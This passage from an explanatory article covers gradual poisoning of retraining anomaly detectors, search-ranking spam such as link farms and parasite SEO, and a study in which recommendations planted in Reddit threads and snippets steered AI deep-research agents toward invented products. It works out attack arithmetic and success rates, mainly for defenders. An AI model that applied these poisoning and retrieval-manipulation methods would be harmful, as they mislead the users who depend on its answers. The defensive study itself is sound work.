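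Switching off retraining would stop slow manipulation, but the system could no longer adapt to changes in honest behaviour. A detector trained on a shop's traffic in June would raise false alarms throughout December. Huang and colleagues called repeated retraining perhaps the most desirable and least understood part of learning when adversaries are present.

### The arithmetic for a running average

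The effect is easiest to calculate for a very simple anomaly detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed in detail. The detector treats each item, such as a request to a website, as a point in space whose coordinates are the item's measurements. It keeps a running average *c* of the points it has learned from, called the centre, and accepts a new point *x* only if

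distance(*x*, *c*) ≤ *r*

where *r* is a fixed radius. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful item that lies outside this radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows *c* and *r* and can add points, but can't alter or delete anyone else's.

The best point to add lies on the line from the centre towards the harmful item, exactly *r* from the centre. The detector would reject anything further out, and a point closer in or off to one side would move the centre less towards that item. How the attack progresses from there depends on how much past data the detector keeps.

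Suppose it has a fixed memory, so that the centre always counts as the average of *n* points. Each accepted point updates it like this:

new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*) / *n*

A point on the boundary is *r* away from the centre *c*, so adding it moves the centre by *r*/*n*. The boundary moves with the centre, so the next point can lie *r*/*n* further out. After *i* points, the centre has moved by *i* · *r*/*n*. With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre by 3*r* takes 3,000 points, and the detector then accepts items up to 4*r* from where the centre began.

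If the detector keeps all its history, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on, where *n* is now the number of points the detector had learned from before the attack. These steps add up to approximately

shift = *r* · ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Solving for *i* gives *n* · (e³ − 1) for a shift of 3*r*, or about 19,000 points when *n* is 1,000. Each further *r* multiplies the number of points needed by nearly three. This protection also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

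Many real systems use a rolling window, which drops the oldest point whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov consider this just as insecure as the fixed-memory average, but it is slightly easier to attack. The first points to drop out are legitimate ones near the old centre, so replacing one with a point on the far boundary moves the average by more than *r*/*n*. If the attacker supplies every new point, a shift of 3*r* takes about 1,670 points instead of 3,000.

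### Greedy attacks and planning ahead

A greedy attacker picks the point that moves the centre furthest at each step. Kloft and Laskov found that this is also the best plan for the whole attack against the fixed-memory average and the full-history average, because taking the largest step now never makes a later step smaller.

Planning matters more against a detector that discards whichever stored point is nearest to the new one. Under this rule, a new attack point may just replace an earlier attack point, which gains the attacker little. So the attacker works out, for each stored point, where to place a new point that would replace it and pull the centre furthest. But always taking the largest gain can move the accepted region too far from some honest points for the attacker to replace them, and those points then hold the centre back for the rest of the attack. The attacker sometimes has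 to accept a smaller gain to remove an honest point while that is still possible.

Even so, the rule gave no lasting protection. When Kloft and Laskov simulated 500 attack steps against a memory of 100 points, the centre moved at a steady rate. It moved faster when each item had more measurements, and with many measurements this detector was less secure than the simple average.

### When honest data pull the centre back

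So far the attacker has supplied every new point, which is rare in practice. Suppose instead that attackers supply a share *v* of the data, and that the honest points still average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved a distance *D*, an average new point has two effects on it:

- attack points push it outwards by *v* · *r*/*n*
- honest points pull it back by (1 − *v*) · *D*/*n*

The pull grows with *D* while the push stays the same, so the centre settles where they are equal:

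*D* = *v* · *r* / (1 − *v*)

At 10%, this is 0.11*r*, no matter how long the attack lasts. In the table below, the two middle columns assume that attackers supply all new data and that *n* is 1,000. The last column gives the share they would have to exceed if honest data kept arriving at a detector with a fixed memory.

| Shift of the centre | Attack points, fixed memory | Attack points, all history kept | Share of data needed |
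|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 180 | 197 | 15% |
| *r* | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 2*r* | 2,000 | 6,389 | 67% |
| 3*r* | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

The top row shows that keeping all history hardly helps when the harmful item is already close to normal. It helps only if the history is long: with a million earlier points, the same small shift would take about 197,000 new ones.

The limit on *D* is a strong result, but it depends on several assumptions that a defender should check.

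The attackers' share *v* has to stay small at all times, so a low yearly average isn't enough. With *n* = 1,000 and *v* = 10%, the centre moves halfway to its limit in about 770 points. If honest traffic nearly stops overnight and the detector learns from each point as it arrives, how far attackers can move the centre depends on their share during those hours.

The formula also gives an average outcome. When the memory is short, the centre can move further than that by chance, and this variation shrinks as *n* grows. Kloft and Laskov's simulation matched the formula closely with a memory of 100,000 points.

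Another assumption is that the distribution of honest data does not change. If customers' behaviour drifts towards the harmful item for ordinary reasons, the honest points move the centre towards their new average, and the attacker starts closer to the goal.

The least realistic assumption is that the detector keeps accepting every honest point. As the centre moves, the honest points farthest from it fall outside the radius, and those are the points that would have pulled it back hardest. If the detector rejected half of the honest points, attackers who sent 10% of the data would supply 18% of what it learned from. That would move the centre further and exclude more honest points, so the attack could speed up.

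Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to limit false positives. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction *α* of honest data, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning. The limit on the shift then becomes

*D* ≤ *r* · (*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *α*))

With *v* = 10% and *α* = 0.5%, this comes to 0.117*r*, barely more than before. With *α* = 2.5%, it is 0.140*r*. The operator needs enough data to measure such a low rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. If the normal rate is 0.1% and the limit is 0.5%, 500 honest requests are too few to tell the two rates apart, because they should contain about one false alarm normally and two or three at the limit. A sample of 10,000 should contain about 10 normally and 50 at the limit.

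### The same detector on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of exploit, which are requests that take advantage of a flaw in a web server. In one test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 points and used the nearest-point rule. The attacker got every exploit through by replacing at most 35% of the stored points. The centre moved about half as fast as the simple average, probably because the attacker had to build real requests and could only approximate the ideal points.

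The attacks needed so few points because the exploits were close to normal traffic. They lay between 0.058*r* and 0.179*r* outside the boundary, far less than the 3*r* in the example above. From these distances the researchers calculated that an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. An attacker who supplied 10% would succeed with five of the 20 exploits.

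They then checked one of these predictions by simulation. For an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This agreement is impressive, but the test covered only one exploit and one small collection of requests. Some of the agreement also arose because the researchers had made the exploits resemble ordinary requests in everything except the harmful part.

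It would be easy for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic on a quiet site but hard on a popular one, so a defender has to calculate *v* separately for each site, customer or topic on which a detector trains.

### A backbone network that retrains every week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a more elaborate detector on Abilene, a network with 12 hubs that carried traffic between American research institutions. The detector measured traffic on 54 links every five minutes to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic to make it unreachable.

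The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so four directions were enough to describe most of the variation. The detector split each set of 54 measurements, *y*, into two parts:

*y* = *y*ₙ + *y*ₐ

The four directions can explain the normal part *y*ₙ, and *y*ₐ is the remainder. The detector raised an alarm if the squared length of *y*ₐ exceeded a threshold.

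An attacker can exploit the way PCA finds directions of variation. Before the flood, the attacker sends bursts of extra traffic along the route the flood will take, so that the links on that route vary together. This shifts one of PCA's normal directions towards that route. When the flood comes, the detector classes much of it as normal variation, and the remainder stays below the threshold.

Rubinstein and colleagues first tried this within a single week of training, using real Abilene traffic. With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% when an attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one hub added more whenever that traffic was already heavy, which increased mean traffic on the affected links by 10%. It missed 38% when the attacker had complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but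 even a local view was enough to cause much of the increase in missed floods. The percentages are averages over floods launched in every five-minute period, so an attacker who failed once could try again.

An earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave a similar figure of 24% for the same increase in traffic. It also reported that adding more principal components, an obvious repair, did not help.

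To test the gradual attack, the researchers retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector had flagged. The attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of floods when the weekly increase was 5%, and more than 70% when it was 15%. The slowest increases took many weeks to do comparable damage.

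Removing flagged data failed because the detector had learned from the previous week's added traffic. On the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, and this rate hardly changed from week to week, so an operator watching it would have had little reason to investigate. On the 15% schedule, the rate started higher but had fallen to the same level after about a month, because the detector had learned to accept the traffic. A falling rejection rate can therefore mean that an attack is succeeding.

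The researchers say the gradual attack needs far less added traffic than the one-week attack, but this depends on how you measure it. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% by the third week, while the one-week attack needed a rise of about 18% to make the detector miss half the floods. The gradual attack's clearer advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

The multi-week experiment used simulated traffic, modelled on one real week, because the real data changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The researchers argue that PCA ought to succeed on stable traffic, which is the easy case, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the exact timetable of an attack, since large natural changes in traffic might hide a real attack or undo its progress.

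### Replacing averages with medians

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, still looks for the main directions of variation but measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.486 × median of |*x* − median(*x*)|

The constant makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose five traffic measurements are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their standard deviation is 1.6 and their MAD is 1.5. If an attacker raises the last one from 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7. The median stays at 10 and the median distance from it stays at 1, so the MAD is still 1.5.

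ANTIDOTE applies this idea in three places. It searches for the directions with the largest MAD, centres the data on a median instead of a mean, and uses medians to set the alarm threshold. The threshold also allows for more large remainders than a bell curve would, because the researchers found many of them in the traffic. Changing only one part of a detector can make it worse. When the researchers combined the new directions with PCA's old threshold, the threshold was far too low and would have flagged a lot of normal traffic.

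On clean data, ANTIDOTE and ordinary PCA performed about equally well. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) showed that 10% extra traffic badly reduced PCA's ability to separate floods from normal traffic but only slightly reduced ANTIDOTE's. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly every route.

Nelson compared individual routes and found that PCA was already weak on those between Chicago and Los Angeles before any attack, because very little of their traffic showed up in the remainder. ANTIDOTE removed most such weak spots, though traffic entering and leaving at Washington remained a moderate one for both detectors. Defenders should look for weak spots in clean data, because those routes are easier to attack.

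A median resists extreme values only while they are a minority, so an attacker who controls more than half of the relevant data can move it anywhere. In the pet-safety example from the previous section, false votes made up 77% of the votes on one question, so the attacker would have controlled a median over those votes. The poisoning methods in the ANTIDOTE paper were designed to deceive ordinary PCA, so an attacker who expected ANTIDOTE might do better against it.

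### Detectors that were hard to lead astray

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found much stronger resistance in a different kind of system, neural networks that monitor industrial equipment such as water treatment plants. The networks were autoencoders, which compress recent sensor readings into a shorter code and try to reconstruct them. If a reconstruction differs too much from the actual reading, the detector raises an alarm.

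The attacker in their study could falsify a sensor's readings and wanted the detector to accept a reading that was far from the truth. For example, if a full tank appeared nearly empty, the plant would keep pumping until the tank overflowed. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its internal numbers and its retraining schedule. The poisoning counted as a success only if the detector accepted the false reading and the poisoning caused no false alarms on clean data.

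Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to search for poisoned readings. One moved step by step from normal readings towards the attacker's intended false reading, taking smaller steps whenever an alarm went off. The other traced the network's training backwards to calculate how each change in a reading would affect what the network learned. The second was usually more effective, but it took about a minute per step, compared with about a second for the first.

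The attacks worked for changes of up to about 0.4 on artificial wave-shaped signals that ranged from −1 to 1, but changes that large required more poisoned samples than clean ones. Larger changes always set off an alarm, either on the poison itself or on clean data. In the setup closest to real monitoring, where the detector reads the signal in short overlapping pieces, neither program could raise a wave's peaks significantly. The researchers note that attackers usually most want to exceed a sensor's normal maximum.

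They then used recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, choosing ten attacks that involved false sensor readings. Poisoning could not get any of the ten past the detector at full size. When they shrank the attacks, four got through. One of these needed no poisoning because the smaller false reading was already below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. The other three needed only one or two poisoned sequences each, but they failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors.

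The related sensors help because physical laws link their readings. If a tank's level appears to fall while water is flowing in and none is leaving, the readings contradict each other. An attacker who controls one sensor would have to train the model to accept the contradiction, which tends to make its predictions for unaltered readings worse too. On the backbone network, however, extra traffic on a route is physically possible and consistent with everything else the detector measures.

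It is also much harder to make a detector accept a wildly abnormal input than one that was nearly acceptable to begin with. In one of the plant attacks, the false reading was 1.8 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.0, whereas Kloft and Laskov's exploits needed a shift of less than a fifth of the radius.

These results don't prove that the neural detectors are safe. Two search programs failed, but a better one might succeed. The researchers tested only one type of network, on recordings rather than a running plant. They also left out five other attacks because the normal behaviour of the sensors involved had changed between the training and test periods. The evidence is therefore strongest for equipment that behaves steadily, although a system most needs retraining when normal behaviour changes.

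Part of the resistance also came from counting an attack as failed if the detector raised false alarms on clean data. In a real plant, this helps only if somebody sets aside clean data, tests the retrained detector on it, and acts on the result. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false positives depends on the same steps.

### Chatbots and agents that keep learning

The figures from small detectors don't transfer to language models, but a defender can look for the same loop, for example in preference tuning. With the KTO method from the previous section, more upvotes have less effect once an answer has become much more probable than it was in the frozen copy from before tuning, because each further increase in probability lowers the loss by less.

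If the developer makes a new frozen copy before each round, however, the comparison starts again from zero, and the same votes have their full effect again. If a hypothetical campaign doubled the probability of a false answer in each round, five rounds would raise it from 1% to 32%. Real rounds would vary, but a developer can test for the effect by repeating a planted-fact experiment over several rounds, once with the original copy throughout and once with a new copy each round.

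An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks can have a similar weakness without any training. For example, a purchasing agent might record a supplier's price after each order and reject any new price more than 5% above the last one. A supplier who raises the price by 4% each time could then take it from $100 to $160 in 12 orders. If the agent instead compared each price with the average of all its notes, a supplier who stayed 4% above that average would reach only about $113 over the same 12 orders. The first rule corresponds to a short memory and the second to a full history, which has the same drawback as before, because the agent would also be slow to accept an honest rise in costs.

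### Rehearsing a slow attack

A defender can test a system's own retraining process by replaying old data. This takes several months of archived inputs, a harmful item that the current version correctly rejects, and a copy of the system that is separate from the live one. The test works as follows:

1. Replay the archive without poison, retraining on the usual schedule, and record how often each version accepts the harmful item and rejects honest data.
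2. Replay it again with added inputs that move towards the harmful item. The four growth rates from the backbone study, 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% per round, are a reasonable start.
3. Apply the usual filters before each retraining, using the version that would have been in service at the time.
4. Record the share of added inputs that gets through the filters, and the round in which the system first accepts the harmful item.
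5. Repeat with a longer memory, a delay before learning, or a limit on false positives, to see which change slows the attack most.

The defender needs the unpoisoned replay for comparison because some systems drift without any attacker. The defender should also compare each version with an old frozen one, since a slow attack may change too little in a week to show up against last week's version. If the system passes, the defender has shown only that it resists the attacks tried, and a skilled attacker may find a more effective one.

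The following conditions help a defender decide which systems to rehearse first.

| Condition to check | Easier to lead astray | Harder to lead astray |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging new data | Only the most recent version | The recent version and an old frozen one |
| Memory | A short window that outsiders can fill quickly | A long history, or a short and a long window that must agree |
| Attackers' possible share | High at quiet hours or on rare topics, even if low overall | Low everywhere, with caps on what each contributor can add |
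| Rejected honest data | Nobody counts them | Learning pauses when false positives pass a set limit |
| Distance to the harmful item | The system almost accepts it already | It lies far outside anything in the training data |
| Links between measurements | An outsider can change one without contradicting the others | Several measurements must agree, and different parties supply them |
| Statistics used | Means and variances, which a few extreme values can move | Medians and similar measures, with honest data in the majority |
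| Time before learning | The system learns from each input at once | Inputs wait until someone has checked the whole batch |
| Natural change | Large and unexplained, so an attack blends in | Small, or tied to known causes such as holidays |

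## Recognising manipulation of search rankings and AI answers

A search engine uses things it can measure, such as the words on a page and the links to it, to estimate how useful people will find the page. Site owners can change most of these. Search engines have repeatedly switched to measurements that were harder to fake, and site owners have then found ways to fake those too. AI answers have the same problem because many chatbots find their material through a search engine.

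### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page contained the words of a query. If each occurrence is worth one point, a page that repeats "pizza" 50 times scores 50 and an honest restaurant's page might score 5. Later formulas gave each repetition less weight. In BM25, a widely used one, a word that occurs *n* times contributes (ignoring the length of the page and how rare the word is):

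score = *n* · (*k* + 1) / (*n* + *k*)

With a typical *k* of 1.2, one occurrence of a word scores 1, five score 1.77 and fifty score 2.15. The score always stays below 2.2, so repeating a word soon adds little. Adding different words still helps, because each is counted separately. A plumber's page that names 200 towns can match searches for a plumber in any of them.

Examples of keyword stuffing in Google's spam policies include blocks of text listing cities, lists of phone numbers, and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. Some site owners hide the extra words from human visitors, for instance as white text on a white background, or show them only to a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages. A defender can detect this by fetching the page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, then comparing both copies with what appears on the screen.

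### PageRank and link farms

The owner of a page controls its words but has less control over who links to it. Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, therefore scored pages by their incoming links. Their PageRank formula counts a link for more if the page it comes from has a high score and few other links:

*PR(A)* = (1 − *d*) + *d* · [ *PR(T₁)*/*C(T₁)* + … + *PR(Tₙ)*/*C(Tₙ)* ]

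Here *T₁* to *Tₙ* are the pages that link to page *A*, and *C(T)* is the number of links on page *T*. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, is the share of a page's score that it passes on. A page with no incoming links gets 1 − *d*, or 0.15, which is the base score *b* in the sums below.

A link farm is a set of pages that exist to raise another page's score. Suppose someone creates 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to a target page. Each has the baseline score *b* and passes on 0.85*b*, so the target's score is *b* + 100 · 0.85*b* = 86*b*.

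The target can do better by linking back to all 100 pages. Each farm page then gets a hundredth of what the target passes on. If *t* is the target's score and *f* is a farm page's score:

*f* = *b* + 0.85 · *t*/100

*t* = *b* + 0.85 · 100 · *f*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *t* = 86*b* + 0.7225*t*, so *t* is about 310*b*. The link back multiplies the target's score by 3.6 and costs nothing to add.

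The farm works because every page receives a base score just for existing, and pages cost almost nothing to make. The 101 pages together hold about as much score as 101 average pages would, but the owner has arranged the links so that 46% of it ends up on one page.

This arrangement also makes a farm recognisable. Its pages link densely to one another and to one target, while few outside pages link to any of them. The farm's pages often appear at about the same time and use the same wording in their links. Google's policies list other, more common signs of bought or traded links, including partner pages made only to exchange links, links in the footers of many unrelated sites, and forum signatures stuffed with search terms. None of these signs is conclusive, since members of a trade association, for example, may link to one another for good reasons. But honest groups usually also have links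 from outside sites and visitors who arrive through those links.

### TrustRank, and what it costs new sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, removed the free base score. People first check a small number of "seed" sites by hand, and only those sites receive a starting score. The rest of the formula stays much the same:

*T(p)* = (1 − *d*) · *s(p)* + *d* · Σ *T(q)*/*C(q)*

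The sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*. The starting score *s(p)* is an equal share for each seed and 0 for every other site.

The 100-page farm now has nothing to pass on, so the target's score is 0 if no trusted site links to it. If an outside link brings the target an amount of trust *e*, the loop still amplifies it. The equation becomes *t* = *e* + 0.7225*t*, so *t* is about 3.6*e*, however many pages the farm has.

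| Farm pages | PageRank, target doesn't link back | PageRank, target links back | TrustRank, target links back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5*b* | 34*b* | 3.6*e* |
| 100 | 86*b* | 310*b* | 3.6*e* |
| 10,000 | 8,501*b* | 30,634*b* | 3.6*e* |

This protection disadvantages new honest sites, which also score 0 until a trusted site links to them, directly or through a chain of other sites. Trust fades quickly along such a chain. If every page has 20 links, a page three links from a seed gets less than a ten-thousandth of the seed's score through that route. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on some 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine, with 178 seeds. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so no trust could reach them.

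A score of 0 therefore means "unknown" as often as "bad", and a defender who treats it as proof of spam will exclude newcomers. The harm will be worst in languages and trades where nobody picked a seed. It makes more sense to require a high score where manipulation is most profitable, such as in searches for loans, and a low one elsewhere.

### Google bombing

Hand-checked seeds don't help much when the manipulators own real, well-connected sites. Google credited the words of a link to the page it pointed to, because those words often describe a page better than its own text does. In 2003 bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to the official White House biography of George W. Bush. The biography became the top result for that phrase, although the phrase didn't appear in it.

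The bloggers needed few links because hardly any other page was competing for the phrase. The rare words in the SpamBayes filter were easy to shift for the same reason. Google announced an algorithm against such pranks in January 2007, more than three years later. It said the pranks had been a low priority because they affected phrases few people searched for.

The sign of a Google bomb is that many sites suddenly use the same unusual phrase to link to a page that doesn't contain it. A nickname can spread in the same way without any plan, so the timing of the links and the sites' other links to one another also matter.

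### Borrowing a reputable site's standing

When a ranking favours trusted sites, the cheapest way to rank highly may be to rent or buy space on one. This works because Google, according to its policies, generally presumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

One version is to buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse, along with the links that still point to it. Google gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site. In the other version, a reputable site publishes an outsider's pages for a fee. Fortune (2024) reported that the search consultant Lily Ray called these outsiders "SEO parasites" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well). Two months later, Google announced rules against both practices and against mass-produced pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*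 (2024) explains the rules to site owners.

Google's reviewers check whether the host site had a real part in outside content, since such content isn't a violation in itself. In one of Google's examples, a business publication carries an article linking to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article names no author or editor, isn't linked from any menu, doesn't match the site's design, and duplicates text from the marketplace. Google would likely act against the article. It probably wouldn't act against a news site's new cooking section by a named freelancer if the interviews are original and the site's editors oversee them, even if the section is full of affiliate links (links that earn the publisher a commission).

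Google now has two remedies. For searchers outside the European Economic Area, it can take manual action against the pages, meaning that a person imposes a penalty. For searchers inside the area, it may instead rank the pages on their own merits, separately from the main domain, under a change that Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates to 28 August 2026. This removes the advantage the pages gained from the domain without adding a penalty, so it does less harm when the reviewers are wrong.

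### Mass-produced pages

A site owner can also avoid competition by publishing a separate page for each of many rare searches. If each page brings in two visitors a month, 100,000 pages bring in 200,000. Copying text from other sites once made this cheap, and AI has made it cheaper. Google calls the practice "scaled content abuse" when the pages exist mainly to manipulate rankings and give readers little, however the owner produced them.

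On his site GSQi, the consultant Glenn Gabe described several sites that lost traffic in Google's August 2026 spam update. One, which made its money from affiliate links, disappeared from the results for over 14,000 queries. Its pages had long blocks of text at the bottom that a detector rated as very probably AI-generated. Another had more than 1.5 million pages in Google's index, many of them built from templates.

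A high detector score is weak evidence here, because the rule concerns a page's value to readers, not who or what wrote it. Better evidence is dozens of pages that differ only in the name of a town or product, a site that publishes faster than its staff could check, or pages with a new date but no new text. However, an honest bus company may also need a thousand near-identical timetable pages, each with the correct answer to a different question.

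### How planted text reaches an AI answer

A chatbot that retrieves its material usually works in these steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more web searches.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list, with a short extract (a snippet) from each page.
3. The software passes the snippets, or the full text of some pages, to the model.
4. The model writes an answer from this material and may cite the pages.

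Someone who wants to influence the answer has to get text through step 2, so anything that raises a page's search ranking can also get it into AI answers. Writing a new page that ranks well is slow, so it is often easier to add a comment, a review or an edit to a page that already ranks well, such as a popular thread on the discussion site Reddit.

Unlike poisoned training data, retrieved text competes with only the few other pages the search returned. But its influence is narrower, because it affects only the questions whose searches return it.

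In May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this route in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied three openly available deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, investments and how to cancel a subscription.

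When the questions were first run without interference, pages that any user can write on, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same pages kept coming back. One YouTube video turned up for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict anyone's exact question.

The researchers then invented a product or business for each topic and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words for it. Their software intercepted the search results and added the recommendation to the snippet of the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often for that topic, so nothing was posted online. In a second experiment, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using three target pages per topic.

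| Agent and method | Planted text reached the agent | Report named the invented product, all runs | Report named it, runs where the text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one snippet | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM, one snippet | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink, one snippet | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, three full threads | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| STORM, three full threads | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
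| OmniThink, three full threads | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, which matches the top half of the last column. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. Each of these overall rates is the product of the other two figures, so for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

The full-thread results are the better guide to a real attack, because the snippet experiment assumes that the search engine would choose the planted sentence for its extract of about 25 words, which an attacker can't count on. In the full-thread experiment, the planted text still worked when it was only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent had retrieved.

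Parts of the experiment's design made the attack easier. The researchers chose their target pages after seeing which pages the agents retrieved for these same questions, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. Moderators also had no way to delete the text. Other choices made the attack harder, notably putting the text at the very end of a thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so the percentages may not hold for current products.

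The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without polluting the live web, but they counted the agents' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%, or three of 748. OpenAI's agent looks much less exposed on this measure, although it may have read pages it didn't cite.

The topic affected the results as much as the choice of agent did. When the planted text got through, an invented roadside assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said people were already trying this on them. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

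### Why automatic filters miss it

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. A filter for odd-looking text failed because the planted sentences were smoother than what people write on forums, so it would have removed honest comments first. Comparing finished reports also failed. The manipulation changed only a name or a sentence, so a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

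Blocking all the listed user-written sites stopped the attack. The paper describes this as lowering the quality of the reports, but the measured score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The paper acknowledges that the scale isn't very sensitive to where information comes from, and blocking was tested only on Co-STORM. Even so, for questions about medicine or money, the trade-off looks better than the abstract suggests.

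A reader or tester can look for signs that these filters do not check for. A recommended name may appear nowhere outside one thread, or the praise may come from an account that has never posted about anything else. The most direct check is to run the question again without the suspect page. If the recommendation disappears, it depended on that page.

The same check works for false customer-support numbers, which a fraudster can plant so that people looking for help call the fraudster. In the Cornell Tech study, questions about cancelling a service had the most recurring user-written pages, with 48 for the cable company Comcast in STORM's searches alone, so support questions are a natural target. A number is suspect if it doesn't appear on the company's own site, or if it is listed online as the helpline of several unrelated companies. Software that answers support questions should take the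 number only from the company's own domain.

### Companies that rank themselves first

The self-promoting "best of" lists that Germain found are a less secretive way to influence AI answers. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* analysed 18,084 questions about software and found that 34% to 47% of the lists that search engines and chatbots cited were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed who was behind them.

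These lists seem to have worked well until early 2026. In January, according to Ray, in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, several software companies lost between 29% and 49% of their visibility in Google, an index based on how prominently their pages rank. All of them had published such lists. Ray gave the counts for each site, and for the six with both a stated loss and a count they look like this:

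| Visibility lost | Self-promotional lists | Share of the section's pages |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 191 of about 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 228 of 2,780 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 76 of 1,980 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 267 of 2,790 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 340 of 7,700 | 4.4% |
| 29% | 10 of 1,700 | 0.6% |

If the lists had caused the losses, sites with more lists should have lost more, but the table has no such pattern. The sites with the largest and the smallest losses had the same share of lists. Ray also looked for common features only among sites that had fallen, so the analysis can't show how many sites with such lists did fine. Many of the same companies were mass-producing articles, probably with AI, and putting new dates on old pages, which Ray acknowledged could also have caused the losses.

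Later figures suggest otherwise. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) examined 5.32 million search results. Lists of all kinds still appeared on 55.1% of first pages, and the typical list published by a vendor had gained traffic since January, according to *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) in the trade publication PPC Land. Google may have demoted some of the sites that used such lists most crudely, but it hadn't demoted lists as a format.

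In October Ray published measurements of a different effect in Google's AI answers. Rijo (2026) reports, in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, that citations of self-ranking lists had fallen by 38%. Across 100 searches for business software, when an AI answer did cite such a list, 83% of the time it left out the list's publisher and recommended rivals instead. Ray had argued earlier, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, that these lists could help a company's competitors.

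The 83% figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the lists are useless. A company that appears in 17% of answers when its list is cited might have appeared in 5% without the list, or in 30%. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes data from the firm Scrunch that do include a comparison. When AI answers cited a brand's own list, they named the brand 39% of the time and recommended it outright 7% of the time, against 19% and 4% in the comparison group. Both results can be true, since a list can improve a brand's chances even if most self-promoters get no recommendation. But Scrunch's comparison wasn't an experiment either, and brands whose lists attract citations may simply be better known. Both parties also have money at stake, since Ray advises sites that Google has penalised and Scrunch sells services to brands that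 want to appear in AI answers.

Such lists are easy to recognise. The publisher ranks itself first, the article claims extensive research but describes no tests, and the year in the title has been updated though little else has changed. Ray also found companies agreeing to include one another in their lists, much as websites have traded links.

### Google's rule for AI answers

In March 2025, Google's policies defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The current definition covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, explicitly including attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google dates this change to 15 May 2026 in its change log and calls it a clarification, so in the company's view the rule already applied.

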